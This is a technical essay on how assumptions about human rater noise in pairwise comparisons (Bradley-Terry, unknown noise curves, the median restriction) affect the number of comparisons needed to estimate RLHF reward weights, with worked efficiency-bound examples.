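# The sample cost of distrusting models of human rater noise

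## What does a model of rater noise assume, and what is its sample cost?

Learning from pairwise comparisons means estimating how good things are from judgements about which of two is better. Psychologists worked out the statistics in the 1920s for impressions that no instrument measures, and chess's Elo ratings use the same idea. AI developers now use it to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A human rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such comparisons, a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a number, called its reward. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

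Raters make mistakes, get tired and disagree, so inferring rewards from their picks requires an assumption about how picks go wrong. Most developers assume a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard reward model from it and calls it "a useful approximation of human preferences". If the formula is wrong, the rewards can stay wrong however much data the developers collect. Assuming less guards against that, but each comparison then gives less information about the rewards, so developers need more comparisons. How many more depends on which part of the formula they drop.

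### Two responses and a label

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, use a simple version of the set-up that much of the theory shares. Each response has a list of d numbers, its features. For a language model these can be the values that feed its last layer. Subtracting one response's features from the other's gives the feature difference x. The reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights b, so the reward difference between the two responses is

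v = x'b = x₁b₁ + x₂b₂ + … + x_d b_d.

The label y is 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate b from x and y for n comparisons, without observing v.

The noise curve F, which statisticians call the link function, turns the reward difference v into the probability that the rater picks the first response: P(y = 1 | x) = F(v). F rises with v. It should not matter which response we call the first, so F(−v) = 1 − F(v), and therefore F(0) = 1/2 when the two rewards are tied.

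The Bradley-Terry model sets F(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)), the logistic curve. Under this model, a rater picks the better response 73% of the time when the reward difference is 1, and 90% of the time when it is 2.2. Fitting b is then ordinary logistic regression on x. An older alternative, the normal curve, goes back to Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In Thurstone's account, an observer's impression of the same specimen varies between occasions and follows a bell curve, whose spread Thurstone named the discriminal dispersion. The observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. Replacing the bell curve with another distribution gives a different noise curve, so choosing F amounts to choosing a distribution for the rater's momentary error.

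### From a known curve to a bare majority

The strongest assumption is that the curve F is known, for example that it is logistic, so that only the d numbers in b remain to be found. This is a parametric model. It allows for hesitation near ties and little else. Under this model, a rater picks nearly at random between two almost equally good summaries but almost never errs between a true summary and a plainly false one. The formula fixes in advance how quickly errors become rarer as the difference in quality grows.

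Real raters also click the wrong button. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration of RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers uniformly at random. They did so because human error does not fall to zero even when the reward difference is extreme. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the modeled chance of a correct answer levels off at 95%. They did not explain why they chose 10%, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead fits the share of random answers to the data.

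The next step is to leave the whole shape of F open. F may climb steeply, flatten out early or have a plateau in the middle, as long as it is the same curve for every comparison. This is a single-index model, in which x affects the label only through the single number v. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) brings this assumption from econometrics to language models and lets F be any cumulative distribution function. The model covers the wrong-button rater, whatever the rate of slips. It also covers a rater who favours the response on the left, provided the developers shuffle the order, because the bias then averages out into a symmetric curve.

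A common curve still requires that two comparisons with the same v have the same chance of error, but errors are more likely on hard prompts even when v is the same. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) keeps the logistic shape but divides the reward difference by a noise scale that depends on the prompt, on the assumption that raters are less sure when the task is unclear. Suppose a reward difference gives 90% correct picks on a clear prompt. On a prompt with twice the noise scale, the same difference gives 75%, so no single F fits both.

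Both numbers are above one half, though, and the median restriction requires only that the rater pick the better response more than half the time. In econometric notation, y = 1 when v + u ≥ 0, where u is the rater's error and has median zero for every x. The restriction assumes nothing else about u, so its spread may depend on the prompt, the topic or the length of the responses in ways nobody has specified, and raters may even do worse on some large reward differences than on small ones. The drawback is that the estimates then show only whether a choice probability is above or below one half, not by how much (*Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model*, 2013).

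Some raters don't meet even this assumption. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's outputs to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. Whenever GPT-3.5 writes the better response, that annotator picks the worse one. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, includes a short-sighted rater who gives more weight to the end of a clip and so will tend to choose wrongly when the beginning decides which clip is better. Averaging over more comparisons can't correct these errors, because the majority of the answers are wrong.

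### When there is only a list of items

In some problems, the items have no features. Raters compare items from a fixed list, such as chatbots on a leaderboard, and the goal is to estimate the probability M_ij that item i beats item j for each pair. Assuming a common curve F in this setting means assuming that M_ij = F(w_i − w_j), where each item i has a single quality score w_i.

Strong stochastic transitivity drops both the curve and the scores. It assumes only that the items have an order and that a better item beats every third item at least as often as a worse item does. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example that this assumption allows but a common curve does not. Four cars are ranked 1 to 4 on both comfort and fuel economy. Buyers always take the more economical car if it gains at least 10 kilometres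 per litre, and otherwise go by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6/8 of comparisons, car 3 beats car 4 in 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 in 7/8, and car 2 beats car 4 every time. Under a common curve F, the first two figures force w₁ − w₂ > w₃ − w₄. Adding w₂ − w₃ to both sides gives w₁ − w₃ > w₂ − w₄, so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but it wins less often. No choice of F can therefore fit these buyers, although it is not unusual for a buyer to have two criteria and a threshold.

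Strong stochastic transitivity can also fail when some items are harder to judge than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone thought it probably safe to assume equal ambiguity for lifted weights, since the cylinders look alike and careful experimenters keep them at the same temperature, but unlikely to be true of English compositions. An essay that is slightly better than a plain, competent one but much more divisive may beat a poor essay less often than the competent one does. It still wins more than half the time, as weak stochastic transitivity requires, which is the form the median restriction takes for a list. Shah and colleagues proved that this assumption helps hardly more than assuming nothing when estimating the table M. Their result covers estimating the probabilities; finding the order of the items is a separate and often easier problem.

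A model that assumes no structure allows preferences to form cycles. A rater may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for brevity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles to raters judging different pairs on different attributes. When majority preferences form a cycle, no set of rewards can agree with all of them. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, can still rank such items by counting wins, but "better" then means "beats the others more often on average".

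### Why the scale of the reward goes missing

Suppose a model has two features, weights b = (2, −0.5) and a logistic curve. If the weights are doubled to (4, −1) and the curve is stretched so that it needs twice the reward difference to reach any given probability, every comparison has the same chances as before. A learner who knows the curve can tell the two cases apart because the formula sets the unit of reward, which is log-odds in Bradley-Terry. If the learner doesn't know the curve, no number of comparisons will distinguish them. *Distributed Estimation and Inference for Semi-parametric Binary Response Models* (2022) gives the same reason for the median restriction, where multiplying both the weights and the rater's error by a positive constant leaves every label unchanged.

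So the target is now only the direction of b, meaning the relative weights of the features. Researchers fix the length by convention. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) sets the first weight to 1 or −1, and others set the length of the whole vector to 1. Horowitz also requires the first feature to vary continuously. Under the median restriction, we can learn at most which side of zero v falls on for each x, so if x took only a handful of values, many directions would give the same answers.

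If the noise scale differs by prompt, as in the model of Khorasani and colleagues, more information is lost because each prompt has its own unknown scale factor. We then cannot tell from binary labels whether 75% agreement reflects a small difference in quality or a large one that raters found hard to see.

How much losing the scale of the rewards hurts a developer depends on the next stage of training. If that stage weighs reward against a fixed penalty for drifting from the original model, doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty. Kallus instead fixes the permitted amount of drift, so the best model stays the same if all rewards are rescaled or if a constant is added to all rewards for one prompt. Nishimori and colleagues require only that the reward put the responses in the right order. That is enough for the trained model to improve on the original, which is a much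 lower bar than reaching the best model.

### Converting rates into comparisons

Theorems about estimators seldom come as a number of comparisons. They usually bound the error by something like

error ≈ C · n^(−r) + B.

Here r is the convergence rate, C is a constant, and B is the misspecification bias, which is the error that remains even with unlimited data because the assumed noise model is wrong. Each of the three needs a different remedy.

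Halving the part of the error that shrinks takes 2^(1/r) times the data. With a known curve, r = 1/2 (in the linear set-up the error is of order √(d/n)), so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. At r = 1/3, the rate of the classic estimator that relies on the median restriction alone, it takes eight times as many. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons at r = 1/2 and 1,000 times as many at r = 1/3. The gap also widens as n grows. If the constants were equal, an estimator with r = 1/3 would need n^(3/2) comparisons to match what an estimator with r = 1/2 does with n: about 32,000 in place of 1,000, or a million in place of 10,000. The constants are never exactly equal, so these figures are a guide to how the required number of comparisons grows, not a forecast for any dataset.

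A worse constant is a milder problem. If C grows by a factor of c, the data must grow by a factor of c^(1/r) to reach the same error, which is c² at the ordinary rate. This multiple is the same for small and large projects. Bias may be too small to notice at first, but more data never reduces it, so it eventually makes up nearly all of the error.

### What noise costs a learner who knows all about it

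A developer needs more samples when raters are noisy, even if the developer knows exactly how noisy they are. Not knowing the noise curve increases the number further. Random flips make it possible to measure the increase due to noise alone.

Suppose that a share e of labels, picked at random, comes out reversed, and that the developer knows e. The new noise curve is

F_e(v) = (1 − e)F(v) + e(1 − F(v)) = e + (1 − 2e)F(v).

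If raters flip their answers with probability e, the response curve runs from e to 1 − e instead of from 0 to 1. The 10% of random answers in Christiano and colleagues' model is the case e = 0.05. The curve is still known, so the rate and the bias don't change. But flips reduce the Fisher information, which measures how much one comparison reveals about v and equals F′(v)² / [F(v)(1 − F(v))]. Its inverse, divided by n, is a lower bound on the variance of regular estimators, so half the information means twice the comparisons. Flips multiply the slope F′ by 1 − 2e. At a tie the denominator stays at 1/4, so the information is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². For e = 0.2 this factor is 0.36, and the developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

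Away from ties the loss is worse, because the flips also make nearly certain labels uncertain. The same formula gives these multiples, whatever the shape of F:

| Share of labels flipped | Comparisons needed near a tie | Comparisons needed where unflipped labels would be right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
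| 30% | 6.3 times | 15.6 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues derived the same factor by studying flips that raters add on purpose to keep their opinions private. These flips multiply their estimator's error by 1/(1 − 2e), so it needs (1 − 2e)^(−2) times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. They proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when rewards and features are bounded. They designed a corrected loss because they could prove a guarantee for plain maximum likelihood, with the flips written into the formula, only at low flip rates. Weng, He and Zhou (2025) showed in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that the correction is unnecessary, because plain maximum likelihood already attains the optimal sample cost.

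All this requires knowing the flip rate e, which labels near ties do not reveal. Near a tie, F_e(v) is roughly 1/2 + (1 − 2e)F′(0)v, so flipping a fifth of the labels looks the same as shrinking every reward by 40%. The evidence about e comes from lopsided comparisons, where F_e levels off below 100%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) also takes the flip rate as known in its theory, but tunes it by cross-validation in practice.

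Developers who ignore the flips avoid the worse constant but get a biased estimate. *ROPO* (2024) calculates the bias for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If labels are flipped with probability e, the fitted probability moves a fraction 2e of the way towards one half. With e = 0.2, a response that should win 90% of the time is given 74%, and more labels of the same kind don't correct the error.

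Errors with no known pattern also leave a bias. Weng and colleagues let a share α of labels come from an arbitrary distribution instead of from random flips. Their bound on the trained model's shortfall then contains a term proportional to α that does not shrink as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Earlier analysis of the same algorithm had put that term at √α, so when 1% of labels are bad, the new term is ten times smaller.

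## What does an unknown noise curve cost when it is the same for every comparison?

Under the single-index model, where every comparison has the same unknown noise curve F, developers can learn only the direction of b. The error in that direction can still shrink like n^(−1/2), as it would if F were known, but reaching the same accuracy takes a constant multiple of the comparisons. That multiple depends heavily on how the features are distributed, and for some distributions it is exactly 1.

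Statisticians find the multiple by comparing two efficiency bounds. Severini and Tripathi (2013), in *Semiparametric Efficiency Bounds for Microeconometric Models*, describe such a bound as the lowest large-sample variance that a broad class of estimators can achieve under given assumptions. If the bound for an unknown curve is 1.3 times the bound for a known one, then even the best estimator needs 1.3 times as many comparisons for the same precision when the curve is unknown.

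### What a different curve could imitate

Let a be a direction at right angles to b, and let u = x'a be the feature difference along it. If we tilt b towards a by a small angle of θ radians, the reward difference changes from v to roughly v + θu. Learning the direction of b means detecting such tilts from the labels.

When v = 1, a logistic rater picks the better response 73% of the time. If u = 1 in half of these comparisons and u = −1 in the other half, a tilt of 0.1 raises the rate to 75% where u = 1 and lowers it to 71% where u = −1. No noise curve could produce that gap, because a curve gives every comparison with the same v the same probability.

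Now suppose that u = 1 in every comparison with v = 1. The tilt moves them all to 75%. A learner who knows the curve expects 73%, sees 75%, and infers the tilt. A learner who doesn't know the curve could equally conclude that raters are right 75% of the time at v = 1. So when the curve is unknown, the learner can't use the average label at each v as evidence of the tilt, but can still use differences between comparisons that have the same v.

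### The score and the Fisher information

Bickel, Klaassen and colleagues (2005), in *Semiparametric Inference and Models*, set out the general theory, which starts from a problem with a single unknown number. Here that number is the angle θ, and we pretend for now that the developers know everything else. The log-probability of one label is y log F(v) + (1 − y) log(1 − F(v)). Its derivative with respect to θ is the score:

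s = u · f(v) · (y − F(v)) / [F(v)(1 − F(v))],

where f is the slope of F. For the logistic curve f = F(1 − F), so the score is just u(y − F(v)). At v = 1 a correct pick contributes 0.27u and a wrong pick −0.73u. At the true angle these contributions average out to zero, since correct picks are that much more common.

The variance of the score is the Fisher information. The label y has variance F(1 − F) given x, so the information in one comparison is

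E[w(v)u²], with w(v) = f(v)² / [F(v)(1 − F(v))],

where E means the average over comparisons and the weight w(v) is the information that one label gives about v. For logistic noise it is 0.25 at a tie and 0.09 where raters are right 90% of the time. If all d weights in b are unknown, the same steps give a d-by-d matrix, E[w(v)xx'].

A theorem by Hájek and Le Cam shows that the inverse of the information, divided by n, is a floor under the large-sample variance of any regular estimator. In large samples, the estimator's error behaves like a normal variable with exactly that variance plus independent noise, which at best is zero. An estimator is regular if its large-sample behaviour stays the same when the true value moves by an amount of order 1/√n. This excludes estimators that do unusually well at one special value and badly right next to it. Bickel and colleagues consider the exclusion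 a clear drawback of the theorem, but the local asymptotic minimax theorem covers every estimator and puts the same floor under the worst error over a small neighbourhood of the true value.

### Removing what the curve could explain

A Bradley-Terry learner already has one unknown besides the direction, the length of b. Lengthening b by a small fraction t changes v to v + tv, so the score for t is the score above with v in place of u. If u and v are correlated, a tilt looks partly like a lengthening. To find the information that remains about the tilt, we regress its score on the score for t and take the variance of the residual. Likewise, in ordinary regression with two correlated explanatory variables, only the part of one that the other doesn't predict helps to estimate its coefficient.

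An unknown curve adds infinitely many unknowns. In 1956 Charles Stein found a way to treat them one at a time. Choose any function g and consider the family of curves

F_t(v) = F(v) + t·g(v),

which contains the true curve at t = 0. This is a one-parameter submodel. A learner who has been told that the curve belongs to the family has only t left to estimate, and can do at least as well as a learner who has been told nothing. Each choice of g therefore gives a floor under the variance that is possible with an unknown curve. The highest floor comes from the least favourable submodel, the one whose changes are hardest to tell apart from a tilt.

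We can find it directly. The score for t is g(v)(y − F(v)) / [F(v)(1 − F(v))], which differs from the score for θ only in having g(v) where the other has u·f(v). The task is to choose the function of v that best predicts u·f(v), and that is g(v) = f(v)E[u|v], where E[u|v] is the average of u among comparisons with reward difference v. Subtracting it leaves the efficient score:

s* = (u − E[u|v]) · f(v) · (y − F(v)) / [F(v)(1 − F(v))].

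Statisticians call this step a projection, since it treats scores as vectors and removes the shadow that one casts on the others. Carrying it out for all the features at once gives the two information matrices:

- with F known, E[w(v) · x x'];
- with F unknown, E[w(v) · (x − E[x|v])(x − E[x|v])'].

When the noise curve is unknown, we lose the information in the part of the features that the reward difference predicts. The reward difference is x'b, so it predicts the features perfectly along b. This leaves zero information about the length of b, which is the missing scale again.

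For every other direction, the fair comparison is with a Bradley-Terry learner who must also estimate the length of b. That learner already loses the part of u that is proportional to v. A learner who doesn't know the curve also loses any part of u that depends nonlinearly on v. If u has no such part, there is no further loss.

Requiring F to be rising or smooth doesn't change the bound. A small enough smooth change to a smooth, steadily rising curve leaves it smooth and rising, so these assumptions still allow the changes that the bound depends on.

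### How econometricians found the bound

Econometricians brought Stein's idea to yes-or-no choices thirty years later. Chamberlain (1986), in *Asymptotic efficiency in semi-parametric models with censoring*, studied data where an outcome is visible only for people who cross some threshold, as wages are visible only for people who work. Whether someone crosses the threshold is a binary choice with noise of unknown distribution. Chamberlain minimised the information over all smooth paths of noise distributions, which amounts to searching for the least favourable submodel. The paper also considers noise that depends on the features, where the information about b drops to zero if only the noise's median is restricted.

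*Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators* (Cosslett, 1987) derives an explicit bound for the weights in binary choice and shows when it equals the bound for a known curve. *Efficient Estimation of Semiparametric Models by Smoothed Maximum Likelihood* (Cosslett, 2005) gives the explicit bound in the form used here, as the weight w(v) times the variance of the features among cases with the same v.

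*An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models* (Klein and Spady, 1993) presents an estimator that reaches this floor, so the floor is the actual loss and not only a lower bound on it. In the paper's simulations, the estimator was only modestly less accurate than maximum likelihood with the correct noise distribution. The size of the loss elsewhere will depend on the features, and the two formulas can give quite different answers.

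### A case where ignorance is free

Let x₁ and x₂ be jointly normal feature differences with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Let b = (1, 1)/√2 and let the noise be logistic. The reward difference v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has variance 1.5. The feature difference at right angles to b, u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, has variance 0.5 and is uncorrelated with v. Because u and v are jointly normal, they are also independent, so E[u|v] = 0 at every v and the projection removes nothing.

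Both formulas then give the same information about the angle. The average of w(v) is 0.193, and multiplying by the variance of u gives 0.193 × 0.5 ≈ 0.096 per comparison. The bound on the standard error of the angle is 1/√(0.096n), which is 0.204 radians (about 12 degrees) at n = 250 and 0.102 radians (about 6 degrees) at n = 1,000. In large samples, a developer who knows the noise is logistic can't estimate the direction any more precisely than one who doesn't know the curve's shape.

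The result holds for any weights and correlations, as long as the features are jointly normal. Cosslett singled out this special case in 1987 and noted that in general there is a loss. Statisticians call an estimator adaptive if it performs as well when the nuisance (here, the noise curve) is unknown as it could if the nuisance were known.

We don't need normal features, only that E[x|v] is linear in v, so that the only part of the features that v predicts is the part a Bradley-Terry learner has already lost. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition to prove that a plain logistic fit recovers the direction of b even if the true curve isn't logistic, so long as the better response wins more than half the time and the chance of winning depends only on v. Distrusting the curve therefore requires no extra comparisons in the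 case where it is least needed, since Bradley-Terry already gets the relative weights right in the long run.

### A case where it costs something

Now let u bend with v. Suppose that u has variance 1 and that

u = c·m(v) + √(1 − c²)·e,

where m(v) is a nonlinear function of v with variance 1, uncorrelated with v itself, and e is independent of v and also has variance 1. A share c² of the variance of u is then a nonlinear function of the reward difference. Response length might behave like this. Slightly better responses could be a little longer because they cover more, while much better responses are better because the other one is wrong, and their length has little to do with it.

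If w is the same for every comparison, the information about the angle is w when the curve is known and w(1 − c²) when it is unknown. So a developer who doesn't know the curve needs 1/(1 − c²) times as many comparisons. For c = 0.5, that means 1,333 comparisons instead of 1,000.

A constant weight is a good approximation when all the reward differences are small. Otherwise it matters where the bend is. Suppose that m is a cubic in v, the noise is logistic and v is normal with variance 1.5, as in the free case. A cubic is largest at large reward differences, where raters are nearly always right and their labels carry little information with either kind of learner. Putting these choices into the two formulas gives much smaller multiples:

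| Share of the variance of u that is a nonlinear function of v | Multiple with constant weight | Multiple with logistic weight and a cubic bend |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 25% (c = 0.5) | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 1.83 |
| 90% | 10.00 | 3.48 |

A bend concentrated near ties would instead raise the multiple, but not above 1.43 for c = 0.5 and this spread of rewards.

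The multiple gets large only when v nearly determines u. That could happen if a developer made every pair by taking a good response and spoiling it in the same way, to varying degrees. Comparisons with the same v would then have nearly the same features, leaving almost nothing to compare within a group. Collecting more varied pairs would be a better remedy than collecting many more of the same kind.

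Developers can estimate the multiple before they pay for more labels. E[x|v] depends on the features and b but not on any new ratings, so developers can check whether it is nonlinear in the reward difference v using an approximate b from a pilot study and many unrated response pairs. Computing w(v) also requires a guess at the noise curve, but a rough guess is enough for planning.

### Does the symmetry of comparisons help?

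The curve for a comparison is partly known, because F(−v) = 1 − F(v). This symmetry rules out half of the ways the curve could change, so it might lower the bound.

Knowing that the noise curve is symmetric doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed if the developers shuffle the order of the responses. A change g keeps the curve symmetric only if g(−v) = −g(v). The most damaging change is f(v)E[u|v]. Shuffling makes x and −x equally likely, so E[u|−v] = −E[u|v]. The slope f is the same at v and −v, so the most damaging change keeps the curve symmetric, and assuming symmetry doesn't rule it out.

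In other kinds of data, symmetry can help a lot. *Current status linear regression* (Groeneboom and Hendrickx, 2016) gives an example in which not knowing the noise curve cuts the information about a coefficient by a factor of 4. The model is for events whose timing nobody observes, such as the growth of a tumour in a laboratory animal. The researcher inspects at a random time T and learns only whether the event has happened yet. In the example, the event time is 0.5X plus noise, X and T are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and T − 0.5X corresponds to our reward difference. The information about the coefficient 0.5 is 26.37 if the noise distribution is known and 6.59 if it isn't.

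All of that loss comes from not knowing where the noise is centred. A larger coefficient makes events later on average, and so does noise with a later centre. Wherever the outcome is uncertain, X is still spread evenly between 0 and 2 among cases with the same T − 0.5X. Its average is 1 and its average square is 4/3, so its variance is 1/3. Dividing the average square by the variance gives the factor of 4. If the researcher knew that the noise was symmetric around 0.5, as it is in the example, the loss would disappear. Shuffled comparisons avoid the loss because every feature difference averages zero and the curve has to pass through one half at a tie.

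Chen (2000), in *Efficient estimation of binary choice models under symmetry*, showed that assuming symmetry can give more precise estimates of the weights than Klein and Spady's method. By the argument above, the gain requires features that are not themselves symmetric. Comparison data would have such features if the order of responses were not shuffled, for example if the stronger model's response were always on the left. The learner could then use the assumption to combine evidence from v = 2 and v = −2. Shuffling the labels in the analysis achieves the same thing, provided that raters don't favour one side.

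If raters do favour one side, developers who want to measure by how much need the noise to be symmetric. A constant preference for the left adds the same number to every reward difference, like the constant term in a regression. Cosslett proved in 1987 that no regular estimator of this constant exists if all we know about the noise is that its median is zero. If the noise is also symmetric, the lower bound on the estimator's variance is finite. In sports statistics, the same constant is called home advantage. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, estimate it for basketball with an unknown but symmetric noise curve. They code it as 1 for the home team and −1 for the visitors, so that it changes sign when the teams swap places.

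### What a first-order bound leaves out

The free case is free only "to first order", meaning that the bound ignores every part of the error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), even if only slightly faster. In one of Groeneboom and Hendrickx's proofs, the estimated curve has an error of order n^(−2/5), and the estimate of how the curve responds to a change in the weights has an error of order n^(−1/5). Only the product of these errors affects the weights, and it is of order n^(−3/5). The ratio of n^(−3/5) to n^(−1/2) is n^(−1/10), which is about 0.5 at a thousand observations and 0.25 at a million. Depending on the constants multiplying these rates, the ignored error could be trivial or serious.

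In their simulations, the variance of that estimator was 54% above its theoretical limit with 100 observations, 21% with 1,000 and 8% with 10,000. Some of the excess might have occurred even with a known curve. Theoretical efficiency was also a poor guide to which estimator to use on small samples. With 100 or 500 observations, a simple estimator whose limiting variance is 22% too high beat one of the two that are nearly efficient in theory.

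Bounds of this kind also assume that the information is finite. Groeneboom and Hendrickx point out that it easily becomes infinite, for instance when the noise is spread evenly over a fixed interval. In their simulations, the error then seemed to shrink faster than n^(−1/2). The equivalent for comparisons would be raters who never make a mistake once the reward difference passes some threshold and start making mistakes abruptly below it. Raters who sometimes click the wrong button don't fit this description, because they can make mistakes at any reward difference.

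The bound also leaves out the difficulty of tuning. Efficient estimators usually estimate the curve by smoothing the labels over neighbouring values of v, and someone has to choose how wide a neighbourhood to use. Groeneboom and Hendrickx complain that the literature gives conflicting advice. They use a width proportional to n^(−1/5), while Klein and Spady's theory requires one that shrinks more slowly, between n^(−1/6) and n^(−1/8). At n = 1,000, n^(−1/8) is 1.7 times n^(−1/5), and someone still has to choose the constant of proportionality. All these widths lead to the same limiting variance under their own assumptions, so the bound gives no basis for choosing between them.

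Most of these estimators also discard or down-weight observations where the estimated probability is close to 0 or 1, because the score divides by F(1 − F). In Groeneboom and Hendrickx's example, dropping observations with probabilities within 0.001 of 0 or 1 raises the limiting variance by 5%, and dropping those within 0.01 raises it by 16%. *Indirect Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (2014) calls Klein and Spady's estimator unattractive for applied work because people have found it hard to implement.

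The largest gap between the theory and reward modelling is probably the number of features. The bound assumes that the number of features, d, stays fixed while the number of comparisons, n, grows. If a reward model's last layer has 4,000 features and the developers have 50,000 comparisons, they have about a dozen comparisons per weight, and a large-sample formula may be badly off even if they know the noise curve.

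Theory that lets the number of unknowns grow with the number of items is recent. Song and colleagues give each item its own score and prove that their estimates are asymptotically normal when every pair meets a fixed number of times. They believe theirs is the first such analysis of paired comparisons with an unknown curve. It requires one continuous feature whose range is wide enough to outweigh the noise and the other differences between items combined, which is a demanding condition for any feature of a text.

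*Fisher Random Walk* (2025) applies efficiency bounds to the evaluation of language models, where the unknown functions describe how each model's score varies with the prompt. Its proof uses Stein's reasoning and first assumes that all the scores are known except those of the two models in question. The lower bound for this easier problem also holds for the real one.

Neither approach covers a reward model that learns its features from the same comparisons as its weights, because x then changes during training and there is no fixed E[x|v] to subtract. Kallus therefore replaces the finite list of weights with a general class of reward functions, with guarantees that depend on the class's complexity. These guarantees describe how the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but they don't give a multiple like the 1.33 above.

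## How many more comparisons are needed when only the majority's side is trusted?

If developers drop the common noise curve and assume only that the better response wins more than half the time, they no longer need a fixed multiple of the comparisons used in a logistic fit. The multiple grows roughly in proportion to √n, where n is the number of comparisons in the logistic fit. In the two-feature example from the previous section, matching a logistic fit to 250 comparisons takes about 1,700 comparisons, or 7 times as many. Matching a fit to 1,000 takes about 13,800, or 14 times as many. So many are needed because only comparisons between nearly equal responses can determine the exact direction of b, and raters decide those almost at random.

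### Counting correct predictions

*Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (Manski, 1975) introduced the maximum score estimator, the classic method under the median restriction. Each candidate b predicts that the first response wins a comparison if x'b is positive and that the second wins if it is negative. The maximum score estimate is the b whose predictions match the most labels, regardless of the size of x'b.

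This works because the best prediction for any x is the majority's choice. If raters pick the first response 60% of the time, predicting the first is right 60% of the time and predicting the second only 40%. Under the median restriction, the true b predicts the majority's choice for every x, so no other direction can have a higher expected number of matches. Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2019), in *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions*, describe the method in machine-learning terms as finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on the training labels.

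Manski's first proof that the estimate converges to the true direction was partial. Ten years later, *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (Manski, 1985) gave the complete proof, which allows the noise to have a different spread and shape for every x.

Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, simulated raters with unusual noise to test this. In one design, the reward difference is 1 + z, where z is a feature, and the spread of the noise is proportional to exp(z − 1). At z = 0, the reward difference is 1 and raters pick the better response 90% of the time. At z = 3, the reward difference is 4, but the noise has grown faster and raters are right only 61% of the time. Comparisons of long technical answers could behave like this if the gaps in quality grow with difficulty and the raters' confusion grows faster. Maximum score still converges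 to the right direction, because 61% is a majority. The bias of the logistic fits depended heavily on how the noise varied with z, and in finite samples it was already close to the bias that remains with unlimited data.

*Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* gives a sufficient condition for the majority to always be right. If a rater's impression of each response is its reward plus an error, the condition is that swapping the two errors would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Their difference is then symmetric around zero, so the better response is more likely to win. The errors can be skewed, correlated within the pair, and much larger for some prompts than for others. The condition fails for raters who systematically overrate one kind of response, like the annotator who always prefers GPT-4's outputs.

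Assuming instead that the errors average zero leaves b unidentified, as Powell (1994) notes in *Estimation of Semiparametric Models*. A few huge errors in one direction can balance many small ones in the other, so the average can be zero while most raters pick the worse response.

### A rival that differs only on close calls

In the previous section's example of two normal features and logistic noise, tilting b by θ radians changes the reward difference from v to about v + θu, where u is the component of the feature difference perpendicular to b.

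The tilted direction predicts a different winner only if θu has the opposite sign to v and is larger in size. The fraction of comparisons where this happens is about 0.18θ, or 1.8% for a tilt of 0.1 (about 6 degrees). The reward difference in these comparisons is always smaller than θ|u|, so the raters choose almost at random. For a tilt of 0.1, they pick the better response 51% of the time on average.

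A second population of raters could behave exactly like the first, except that it reverses the odds in this 1.8% of comparisons. Where the first population prefers a response 51 to 49, the second prefers the other one by the same margin. The tilted direction agrees with the second population's majority in every comparison, so it is the true b for that population. The median restriction allows this second population, but a common noise curve would rule it out.

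To learn the direction to within 0.1, a developer has to tell these populations apart. The standard measure of how fast data do this is the expected log-likelihood ratio per comparison. It is roughly the share of comparisons that differ times the square of the difference in probability. The share is of order θ and the difference is of order θ, so the product is of order θ³. In the example it comes to

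0.031θ³ when developers trust only the majority's side, and 0.048θ² when they know that the noise is logistic.

Two hypotheses become reasonably easy to distinguish when the total over all n comparisons reaches about 1. For a tilt of 0.1, that takes about 33,000 comparisons under the median restriction and 2,100 with a known curve. For a tilt of 0.05, it takes about 260,000 and 8,300. In general, under the median restriction, the developers can't detect a tilt θ until nθ³ is near 1, so the error is of order n^(−1/3).

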